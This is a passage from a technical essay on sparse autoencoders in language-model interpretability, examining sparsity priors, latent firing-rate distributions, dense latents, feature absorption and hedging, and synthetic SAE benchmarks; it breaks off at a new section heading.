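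The third departure is the choice of λ. A prior is supposed to come before the data, but researchers often train SAEs with several values of λ and keep one that gives an acceptable balance of reconstruction and sparsity. Bayesian statisticians also estimate priors from data, but they choose the prior that makes the data most probable, which is a different criterion from choosing λ to obtain 64 active latents. Even the value from Lasso theory, √(2 log N), is roughly the size of the largest of N independent noise values, so it reflects the noise and the number of latents rather than the strength of any feature. Tuning removes most of the meaning from the numerical value of λ but doesn't change the shape of R.

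For similar reasons, a histogram of trained latents does not directly test the prior. Suppose the exponential prior is exactly right, with β = 1 and σ = 1, and inference for a single atom is exact. The MAP estimate is then zero on 54% of tokens, although the true value is never zero. Estimates generally have a different distribution from the quantities they estimate, so a fair test must account for the estimator.

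### Three readings of the penalty

A sparsity penalty can be read literally, as a belief about how features fire. This reading is hard to defend for L1, because minimising the loss does not imply the belief, and data that matched it would not be sparse. For L0 the reading is coherent, but a researcher who minimises the penalty still need not adopt it. The literal reading is appropriate when a researcher states the prior and uses it for more than finding a mode, for example to simulate latent values, compare dictionaries by averaging over those values, or report uncertainty.

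The prior can also describe the estimator. The exponential prior predicts that soft thresholding will have a threshold and subtract a constant amount from whatever exceeds it. These predictions hold whatever the researcher believes. Gribonval's result does not affect them, because two priors that lead to the same estimator also imply the same shrinkage. The description is exact for a single atom, but overlap between atoms and the one-pass encoder make it approximate. Wright and Sharkey's measurements on Pythia-70M supported only part of the description.

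The remaining reading is that the penalty biases which dictionary the SAE learns. The comparison of L1 and Gated SAEs is good evidence for this, because correcting the shrinkage in an L1 SAE left most of the gap between them. The prior can indicate which dictionaries will have a low penalty, but the size of the effect also depends on the encoder, the data and the optimisation. Olshausen and Field's experiments on images showed that changing the prior does not always change the dictionary much.

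The argument that prior mismatch misleads interpretability research depends on this last reading, because most claims about SAEs concern what the latents represent. Claims about how strongly a feature fires need only the description of the estimator, and neither kind of claim requires anyone to believe the prior.

A mismatch with the literal prior also does not necessarily cause harm. Sparse features do not match the exponential prior, yet L1 recovers them better than features that do. To show that a mismatch affects the dictionary, we have to compare the average loss of a dictionary made of the model's own features with that of the alternatives. If an alternative has a lower loss, training favours it over the model's features, even when the optimisation works perfectly.

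## How often and how strongly do features fire in language models?

To test a prior, we need to know how the model's own features fire, but most available measurements are of SAE latents. Researchers train an SAE, run it over text and count how often each latent is non-zero. The SAE learned those latents by minimising a loss that matches one of the priors, so the counts partly reflect the prior they are meant to test.

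If an SAE has 16,384 latents and 64 are active per token, the average firing rate is 64/16,384, or 0.39%, whatever the language model is like. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which compares two ways of training BatchTopK SAEs, notes that the mean rate is the same for both by construction.

The training objective also affects the spread of rates around this average, which is not fixed in advance. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) compared standard SAEs with SAEs trained to reconstruct well at every number of active latents up to 128. Latents in the second kind tended to fire less often, and more of them had high activation values. These differences cannot come from the language model's features, because training an SAE does not change those features.

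### Evidence from outside SAEs

Raw activations avoid the problem but provide little information about features. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plotted the entries of activation vectors in Llama-3-8B at three depths. Each distribution had a single peak and a mean of zero. The vectors entering the attention and MLP blocks looked roughly Gaussian, and the intermediate vectors inside those blocks looked roughly Laplace.

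The Laplace shape does not support the L1 penalty. Each entry of an activation vector is a sum over many features, and sums tend towards a Gaussian whatever the distribution of their terms. Even very sparse features can therefore produce almost perfectly Gaussian entries. For example, if 64 of 16,384 equally strong features were active on an average token, independently and along random directions, an entry's excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, would be only about 0.05, compared with 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution.

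Some entries are not centred on zero at all. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows entries in several models that stay large on every token and vary little. Whatever they represent is nearly constant, and an SAE can absorb a constant into its offset b without using any latents. (They differ from massive activations, which are enormous values on a few tokens.)

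Known features give better evidence about rarity. The simplest are features for the identity of the current token, each of which fires as often as its token appears in text. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, counted a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and found a Zipfian distribution, in which a token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. If it were exactly proportional in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the most common token would make up 8.8% of the text, the thousandth 0.0088% and the last 0.00018%. This count doesn't depend on an SAE, but it covers only one kind of feature, and a model may not keep a separate direction for every token.

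Supervised probes could extend the evidence to other concepts. A linear probe is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples, and they could measure the activation along it on every token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests and found them nearly perfect, while no single SAE latent detected such requests well. But they measured how well the probes classify, not how often or how strongly they activate in ordinary text. They also caution that a probe may combine many concepts. Good measurements of firing rate or strength along probe directions are hard to find.

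### Firing rates across latents

In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) give the most direct measurements of how firing rates vary across latents. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token. They then ranked the latents by firing rate on 100,000 unseen tokens and fitted a power law. The exponents lay between −1.00 and −1.20, so the rate falls roughly as 1/rank, though it falls faster among the rarest latents.

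A shared firing rate cannot produce this pattern. If all 16,384 latents had π = 1/256, each would fire about 391 times in 100,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 20. If rates were instead proportional to 1/rank, capped at 100% and with the same average, the hundredth most active latent would fire about 7,400 times and the least active about 45 times. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents on each token but neither rewards nor penalises unequal rates, so the inequality must come from the activations or from training.

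The power law is only a rough description. A straight line on logarithmic axes explained 87% to 89% of the variance, which is unimpressive because ranked data can only fall, so a line can fit fairly well even when they don't follow a power law. The drop at the end is probably more than counting noise, because 45 occurrences are enough to estimate a frequency reasonably well. But a sample of 100,000 tokens provides almost no information about latents that fire less than once per 100,000 tokens.

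*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead reports that, over about 15 million tokens, the logarithm of the firing rate is approximately Gaussian. The two results are partly compatible, because on a plot of rate against rank, a log-normal distribution can look like a power law in the middle and then bends downwards among the rarest latents, as Peter and Søgaard's curves do.

The lowest firing rates are also the most affected by training. Gao and colleagues revive any latent that has not fired for ten million tokens, which discourages rates below about 10⁻⁷. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found two separate groups of firing rates in L1 SAEs. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* also found two groups, with about 60% of latents firing on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in the original. It reports that its very rare latents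 all represented the same feature. Such a large group of duplicates is more likely to be a training failure than a property of the language model.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared more than 600 SAEs, covering seven designs, on models including GPT-2 Small, Pythia and Gemma. They measured each latent's total activation, which combines how often it fires with how strongly, and calculated what share of the latents accounts for most of the activation overall. The table compares their median SAE with two calculations for 16,384 latents with 64 active per token.

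| Share of total activation | Latents needed if all have the same rate and strength | Latents needed if rates fall as 1/rank and strengths are equal | Latents needed in the median SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 75% | 75% | 12% | 11.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42% | 26.6% |

The median SAE is much closer to the second calculation than to the first. Latents that never fire exaggerate the concentration somewhat, and it also varies with the SAE's design. Reaching 90% took 18% of the latents in L1 SAEs, 23% in TopK SAEs and 58% in Gated SAEs.

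These counts don't rule out the possibility that training the autoencoder makes the rates unequal. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes how small initial differences could grow, because latents that are active early receive more gradient, improve and then become useful more often. Ayonrinde also tested the effect of unequal rates by fixing in advance how many tokens each latent could activate on, using either the same number for all latents or numbers that followed a Zipf distribution. When the reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the Zipf allocation preserved the model's predictive performance better, by more than 10%. If features had equal rates, forcing the latents to have equal rates should have done no harm. The experiment doesn't show that Zipf's law is exactly right, since a log-normal allocation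 might have done as well.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on document-retrieval models and found that the latents' frequencies across a document collection were approximately Zipfian, like those of words. They could use the latents in place of words in BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare terms more weight.

### What a shared penalty costs

If each latent had its own firing rate, the spike-and-slab formula that links λ to π would give each its own L0 penalty. With σ = 1 and rates that fall as 1/rank, the hundredth most frequent latent fires on 7.4% of tokens and would have a penalty of 5.1, while the least frequent fires on 0.045% and would have a penalty of 15.4. A shared rate of 1/256 gives both a penalty of 11.1, so both become active at an input of 3.3. That threshold is too high for the frequent latent, which should become active at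 2.2, and too low for the rare one, which should become active at 3.9.

These errors are modest compared with the 160-fold difference in firing rates, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the rate. The mismatch is therefore much larger for the prior than for its thresholds. The exception is features active on more than half of all tokens, which should have a negative penalty, in effect a reward for being active.

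Few SAEs account for differences in how often and how strongly features fire. Plain L1, L0, TopK and BatchTopK treat all latents alike. Chaudhry and colleagues' weighted L1 penalty gives each latent its own β, but it treats rare latents as if they were weak. Ayonrinde's Zipf allocation sets unequal firing rates directly, but the researcher must choose the shape of the curve beforehand.

JumpReLU is an intermediate case, with a single π but a separate threshold for each latent. *Sparse but Wrong* found that these thresholds spread out as the average number of active latents rose, and suggests that this is why JumpReLU performed better than BatchTopK when that number was set too high. A single threshold for all latents can admit too many activations for some and too few for others.

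### Latents that are active most of the time

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Zhang and Wang recorded how often the most frequent latent in each SAE fired. The median across SAEs was at least 99% for L1, Gated and JumpReLU, 75% for BatchTopK and 60% for TopK. Typically only 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fired on more than 90% of tokens, but in one JumpReLU SAE on Pythia 10.18% did, counting activations above 0.01 as firing. The SAEs were not matched for sparsity, and the default settings gave Gated and JumpReLU SAEs many active latents, so SAE design alone may not explain the differences.

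Every sparse prior makes it very improbable that a latent is dense, meaning that it fires on a large share of tokens. When a dense latent does appear, either the model has features that are not sparse, or training produces dense latents that correspond to nothing in the model.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue for the first explanation. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAEs still learned dense latents. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not eliminate dense latents either.

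They then sorted the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B into six types, mostly using JumpReLU SAEs.

| Type | What it tracks | Where and how they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph types mostly before layer 10; correlation with distance |
| Context-binding | Which of a passage's main topics is currently in focus | Middle layers; steering the latent moved the model's continuation towards that topic |
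| Nullspace | A part of the activation vector with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents at layer 25; removing some of them changed how uncertain the model's predictions were |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 20% of dense latents at layer 25; effect on token probabilities |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Early layers; comparison with part-of-speech labels |
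| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | One pair of latents; no clear meaning |

Several of these make sense as dense signals. Every token has a position, and the length of the sentence so far helps a model predict a full stop.

Gao and colleagues had already found similar latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The two densest recurred in every SAE they examined. One fired more toward the end of the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, and the other fired more toward the beginning and was active on about 35%. Both looked as if they would have fired more often without TopK's limit, so capping the number of active latents may hide some of the density.

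The two groups disagree about pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues found that most latents firing on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. They interpret each pair as one line in activation space, which needs two latents because ReLU cannot output negative numbers. Gao and colleagues observed that the less frequent partner always seemed uninterpretable, and conjectured that it was an optimisation failure that only cancelled spurious activity in the other. Both could be right about different pairs, because a position signal that runs from negative to positive needs two latents, while a signal for the presence of a repeated phrase needs only one.

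Other evidence for the artefact view comes from interpretability. Smith and colleagues warn that an average over latents can hide a few that fire very often and mean little, and they recommend weighting the average by firing rate. Zhang and Wang tested whether written explanations of latents could predict the order of their activations. Explanations scored 61.8% for the quarter of latents that contributed the most activation, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs.

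The ablation makes it unlikely that dense latents are purely an artefact of the training procedure, because a procedure that produced them from any data would have produced them again after their directions were removed. But it doesn't show that each dense latent is a single dense feature, because removing the direction of a latent that blends many sparse features would remove the blend too. Sun and colleagues accept this possibility for some latents, and they explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. The safest reading is that the activations contain some dense signals, which the SAE may divide up incorrectly.

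### How strong is an active latent?

Under an exponential prior, small values are always more common than large ones. Even if the prior is correct, noise can move the peak in a histogram of active latents slightly away from zero. With β = 0.1, σ = 1 and exact inference for a single atom, the non-zero estimates peak at about 1.7. A peak many noise widths from zero would be evidence against the prior.

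Gao and colleagues report that the activations of a latent often have several peaks, especially in early layers, but they call this anecdotal and give no counts. Their best-described example is the third densest latent in GPT-2 Small, which marks the first token of a text. Its value there is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. On later tokens it often fires much more weakly and without apparent meaning. They attribute this weak firing to interference from the first-token direction.

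This latent is an extreme case, because the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers of GPT-2 Small, but it shows how histograms can mislead. Most of its non-zero values are small, so a histogram of them might look consistent with an exponential distribution, even though the feature seems to have almost the same strength whenever it is present. A peak near zero may therefore consist of interference.

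Other latents also have two peaks. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark built from 205 latents in Gemma and Llama SAEs, includes five of them because earlier work had described two-peaked latents as particularly high in quality. Since the 205 were hand-picked, the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common two-peaked latents are. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs remove weak activations, which partly explains a gap just above zero, although a threshold alone cannot create two separate peaks.

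Some evidence suggests that one latent tends to fire much more strongly than the others on the same token. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) examined 2,000 activation vectors that an SAE reconstructed well. Each had about 21 active latents. On average, the strongest contributed 49% of the total activation and the second strongest about 10%, and the contributions levelled off after that.

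If the strengths of 21 latents came from one exponential distribution, the largest would account for about 17% of their sum on average (or about a third of the sum of their squares). If their density fell as 1/z² above a threshold, as the horseshoe prior's does in its tail, the largest would account for a little over a third of the sum. The measured figure is higher than either, so a shared exponential prior makes strong latents much too rare. But some latents may be stronger than others whenever they fire, so the result doesn't show that any single latent has heavy tails. The abrupt fall from 49% to 10% also suggests that the strongest latent on each token has a special role.

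Latents differ in how strongly they fire, although it is hard to say by how much. Peter and Søgaard also ranked latents by mean squared activation, which depends on both firing rate and strength, and obtained exponents of −1.03 to −1.27, only slightly steeper than for firing rate alone. This is consistent with latents differing more in how often they fire than in how strongly, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two rankings may order the latents differently.

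The tails of individual latents remain largely unmeasured. A useful study would run several SAE designs on the same activations and report, for a large random sample of latents, where each distribution peaks and how quickly large values become rare. Until then, researchers who simulate features have to guess. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives its artificial features Zipfian firing rates and draws each one's strength from a Gaussian with its own mean and spread, replacing negative values with zero. The tails are therefore lighter than exponential, and the peak is above zero when the mean is positive. This guess is reasonable, but a good score on the benchmark can't confirm that real features follow the same distribution.

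### How the three priors compare

| Prior | Rarity | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Poor: a shared β gives all latents the same rate, and rarity implies weakness | Poor in the cases described so far: some peaks lie far from zero, and one latent often dominates |
| Spike-and-slab | Right form for most latents, but a shared π conflicts with the measured rates | Can fit if the slab has a suitable shape; the flat slab behind L0 predicts almost nothing |
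| Horseshoe | Allows mostly weak and occasionally strong values, but a shared τ has the same fault as a shared π | Tails heavy enough for dominant latents, but the peak is always at zero |

Token counts, SAE measurements and Ayonrinde's experiment all indicate that features fire at different rates, so the evidence against equal rates is strong. The evidence is much weaker on whether absent features are exactly zero, as the spike requires, or merely close to zero, as under the horseshoe. Interference produces small values in either case, so we can hardly distinguish the two from SAE activations.

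The evidence on how strongly features fire counts against a single exponential distribution but is too limited to choose a replacement. A spike-and-slab prior with a separate rate and slab for each latent could fit everything measured so far, partly because it is so flexible. For latents like the first-token one, the slab would have to be centred away from zero, which rules out the zero-centred Gaussian used to derive the L0 penalty. Dense signals such as position fit none of the three priors in their sparse form, and a Gaussian or another continuous distribution without a spike would describe them better.

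## What goes wrong when features occur together?

A prior could give every latent the right firing rate and range of strengths and still be wrong about which latents fire together. The L1 and L0 priors treat latents as independent, and the TopK and BatchTopK priors nearly do. Giving each latent its own β or π would not change this, because the penalty would still be a sum of separate terms, one for each latent.

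Language constantly violates this assumption. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of the token "Canada", on which a model might activate features for countries, North America, nouns and words starting with C. Features for countries and continents are positively correlated, while features for French poetry and Harry Potter are negatively correlated, since a passage about one seldom mentions the other. The extreme case is a hierarchy, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines as a child feature that fires only when its parent fires. For example, a feature for the word "short" is a child of a feature for words starting with S.

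Suppose a parent feature for words starting with S fires on 5% of tokens, and a child feature for "short" fires on 0.1%. If they were independent, both would fire on 0.005% of tokens, and the child would fire alone on 0.095%. In fact both fire on 0.1%, and the child never fires alone. The spike-and-slab formula turns these probabilities into penalties. With σ = 1, and relative to having neither feature active, they are:

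| Active features | Penalty if independent | Penalty under the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Child only | 13.8 | Infinite |
| Both | 19.7 | 13.7 |

In the true distribution, the parent is always on when the child is on, but switching the parent off in those cases lowers the penalty by 5.9 under the independent prior. An SAE can achieve this lower penalty without harming its reconstruction by changing the child's atom.

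### How one latent absorbs another

Let the parent and child have directions p and c, at right angles and of length 1, and let both fire at strength 1. The activation vector is p when the parent fires alone and p + c when both fire. A dictionary of the true directions needs two latents for p + c. The alternative is to keep p and replace c with the merged atom

m = (p + c)/√2

which also has length 1. A single latent on m with strength √2 then rebuilds p + c exactly.

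| Dictionary | Cost of parent alone | Cost of parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | L1 = 1, L0 = 1 | L1 = 2, L0 = 2 |
| p and m | L1 = 1, L0 = 1 | L1 ≈ 1.41, L0 = 1 |

Since the child never fires alone, the second, merged dictionary never has to reconstruct c by itself. It fits every activation vector perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty, so reducing λ does not remove this advantage. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its limit on active latents can also favor the merged dictionary. With k = 1, the true dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 whenever both features fire, while the merged one leaves none.

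The parent latent must now be inactive exactly where the child fires, which is easy to achieve with a ReLU encoder. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, its input is 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when the two occur together. The latent's atom still points exactly along p, so it looks like a clean latent for words starting with S, but it now fires only on words starting with S other than "short". Chanin and colleagues named this failure feature absorption.

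They reproduced absorption with four orthogonal features and an L1 SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one feature, the child, so that it fired only when another, the parent, also fired. The SAE learned one latent that combined the parent and child directions, and the parent's own latent stopped firing when the child was present. The SAE recovered the other two features as before. The parent fired on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so absorption cut the pair's average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25.

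Absorption also brings the latents closer to the independence assumed by the prior. In the "short" example, the parent latent would fire on 4.9% of tokens after absorption and the child latent on 0.1%, never together. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.005% of tokens, which is close to zero. Mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables, falls about sixtyfold, from 0.003 to 0.00005. The fit to the prior improves because the parent latent no longer fires on every token where its feature is present.

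The example assumes that the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. If the parent has strength 2 and the child 1, the parent latent fires at 1 instead of 2, so absorption is only partial. If the parent has strength 1 and the child 2, the dictionary of p and m leaves a squared error of 0.5. Training should therefore favor absorption most when a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

Features outside a hierarchy can also merge if the dictionary has room for an extra latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". With the combined latent, only one latent is active instead of two each time the features occur together.

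### Missing first letters in real models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a task with known answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. They then searched Gemma Scope, a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for this model, for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

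One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, was 0.81, with 1 being perfect. The latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. The second latent's atom was about a fifth as similar to the probe as the first's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

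Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used that contribution. Zeroing the second latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom before zeroing the latent. This is much stronger evidence than a gap in the firing pattern, which could result from a badly trained latent.

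"A is for Absorption" also measures the absorption rate, which is the share of correctly probed tokens on which none of the letter's latents fires and one other latent, aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on spelling. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption also appeared in the paper's own L1 and TopK SAEs, trained on smaller models, so it is not specific to JumpReLU. The measure probably understates the problem, because it misses cases in which the letter's latents fire weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. However, every word has a first letter, which makes spelling an unusually strict hierarchy, so the rates may not carry over to vaguer concepts.

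If co-occurrence causes absorption, disrupting it should reduce absorption. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in their training text with "...". They trained Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries must each reconstruct the input alone. On Gemma 2 2B, masking raised the absorption score (higher is better) from 90.8 to 94.6 at an L0 of 20, but lowered it from 99.0 to 97.3 at an L0 of 80. The first result fits the explanation, and at an L0 of 80 there was little absorption to prevent even without masking. But masking also changes the language model's activations, so the test does not isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

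### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. A different problem arises when the dictionary is too narrow to hold both. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this problem using an SAE with one latent and data with two orthogonal features of strength 1.

Suppose the parent fires on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. If the single atom points along the parent, it misses the child on 5% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the atom slightly towards the child makes the reconstruction a little worse when the parent is alone and considerably better when both fire. Leaving out the offset, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products

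| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Child** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The eigenvector contains 0.24 parts child to one part parent, and it lowers the error to 0.038. The trained SAE learned almost exactly this mixture, with the child's component about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the atom.

The wrong assumption is in the likelihood. In the model x = Dz + ε, any feature without a latent becomes part of the noise ε, which the derivation treats as independent of the latents. When the missing feature is correlated with one that has a latent, that latent's atom absorbs part of the missing feature. In regression, statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. The sparsity penalty contributes little, since the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not its atom includes part of the missing feature.

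A latent can also mix features that don't form a strict hierarchy. When the second feature was more likely to fire with the first but could also fire alone, the SAE's single latent included some of the second feature under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the second feature was less likely to fire with the first, the latent included a negative component of it, and a stronger penalty did not change this. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the first, and the SAE's offset absorbed the second feature's average. An SAE with two latents also recovered both features when they were merely correlated.

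Hedging is harder to detect in a language model because nobody knows which features are missing. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much more the old atoms moved along the new atoms' directions than along random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, this movement was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536. One added latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

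Width therefore creates a dilemma. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but gives absorption more opportunities, and a narrower one does the reverse.

### Too few or too many active latents

The limit on active latents can cause the same kind of mixing even when the dictionary has enough latents for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five orthogonal features, two of which are active on average. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each mixed in part of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation. This second SAE had started training from the correct solution, so the loss itself must have caused the mixing.

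A larger model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 again recovered the features. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Choosing between these two by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

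The paper also proves that when some inputs have more active features than a TopK SAE can use, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. If one latent fires while another active feature goes unrepresented, tilting the latent's atom towards the missing feature recovers some of it. The proof, which leaves out offsets, implies positive mixing even between uncorrelated features, but these did not mix in the experiments. The trained offset probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so an atom only has to correct for departures from that average. This would also explain the negative components, which the proof does not.

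If L0 were only a prior belief about how many latents are active, getting it wrong would be a fairly small mistake. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with σ = 1, expecting 64 active latents instead of 200 raises the L0 penalty from 10.2 to 12.5 and the threshold from 3.2 to 3.5, which a strong feature would still exceed. But TopK and BatchTopK make the expected number a quota, so surplus features must share latents or go unrepresented, however strong they are.

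The starting L0 matters too. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and moved up did not fully recover. JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to the sparsity setting, and their L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms become more alike when many of them contain parts of the same features, so the average should be lowest near the right L0. In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at an L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify known concepts, peaked near 200. Most public SAEs in the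 paper's survey had an L0 below 100.

The agreement between two different measures makes it plausible that many SAEs are too sparse, but the figure of 200 is rough. On one Gemma layer the minimum was broad and shallow, so the proxy is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. The proxy also relies on the model's features pointing in nearly unrelated directions. If a model stores related concepts along similar directions, a correct dictionary would have similar atoms, and the proxy would penalize it for them. There may also be no single right L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others mixed more features.

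### A benchmark with correlated features

Toy models with five or fifty features don't show how these problems combine at scale. *SynthSAEBench* generates activation vectors in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, an average of 34 of which are active at a time. The data follow a spike-and-slab distribution with dependence between the spikes, and the features' mean strengths lie between 4 and 5.

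The generator first draws correlated Gaussian variables, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its variable exceeds a threshold set to give the desired firing rate. It then applies a hierarchy of 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features. A child can fire only if its parent does, siblings never fire together, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. Because the features are correlated and hierarchical, and the recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, the benchmark includes the conditions for both absorption and hedging.

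Because the features are known, two scores can measure how well an SAE recovers them. The first is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its closest feature, averaged over latents. The second is the average cosine similarity between atoms and true directions after pairing them one to one. The comparison covered five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. One design, matching pursuit, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next.

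| Design | Recovery of features | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best; F1 up to about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| JumpReLU | Intermediate; slightly below BatchTopK at high L0 | Intermediate |
| L1 | Poor | Poor |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best |

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post about the benchmark, reports a best average cosine similarity of 0.78 for SAEs. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the same data. The features are linear directions by construction, so more complicated feature shapes can't explain this gap.

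Matching pursuit searches more thoroughly for a sparse code than a one-pass encoder, so it should come closer to the best code under an L0 penalty and narrow the amortization gap. When the number of dimensions fell and the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of the features got worse, because it was rebuilding the vectors from chance overlaps between directions. Closing the amortization gap is therefore not enough to recover the features, and with a wrong prior it may even make recovery worse. Stronger correlations between features likewise improved reconstruction in every design except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly.

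The ranking of designs is less certain than the finding that none recovers all the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on the same benchmark, using the training settings from its own synthetic experiments, and got a different ranking. Its similarity score averages each feature's best match and doesn't require one-to-one pairing.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
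|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In this comparison, Matryoshka came last, and the design with the best reconstruction also recovered the features best. But good reconstruction did not guarantee good features here either. BatchTopK at k = 100 explained 89% of the variance but had a similarity below 0.5.

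Results on language models offer some support for the original ranking. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested SAEs on real models with their suite *SAEBench* and found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual proxy metrics but much better at separating features. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious faults in two of the suite's metrics. At some settings, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they were trained. One, which tests whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier, was negatively correlated with true feature recovery on synthetic data when many latents were removed.

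SynthSAEBench is meant as a minimum standard, on the argument that a design that fails when features are linear and sparse is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is reasonable for failures that all designs share, but weaker for comparisons between designs, because the ground truth is itself a chosen prior. The benchmark's firing rates fall roughly as one over the square root of rank, more gently than the 1/rank that Peter and Søgaard measured in SAE latents. Its average of 34 active features is far below the 200 or so that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for Gemma. Most of its feature strengths are also well above zero, so a threshold can easily separate present features from absent ones. In a version with much more variable strengths, the L1 SAE matched the true directions better than any other design.

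## Does the number of active features stay constant, and is each one a single direction?

Features depend on one another across tokens as well as within them. In a passage about Paris, a feature for France is likely to be active on many tokens in a row. But the prior that Lubana and colleagues derived from the SAE's loss assumes that latents on different tokens are independent draws from one distribution, regardless of how far into the text the tokens are.

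### How activations change along a text

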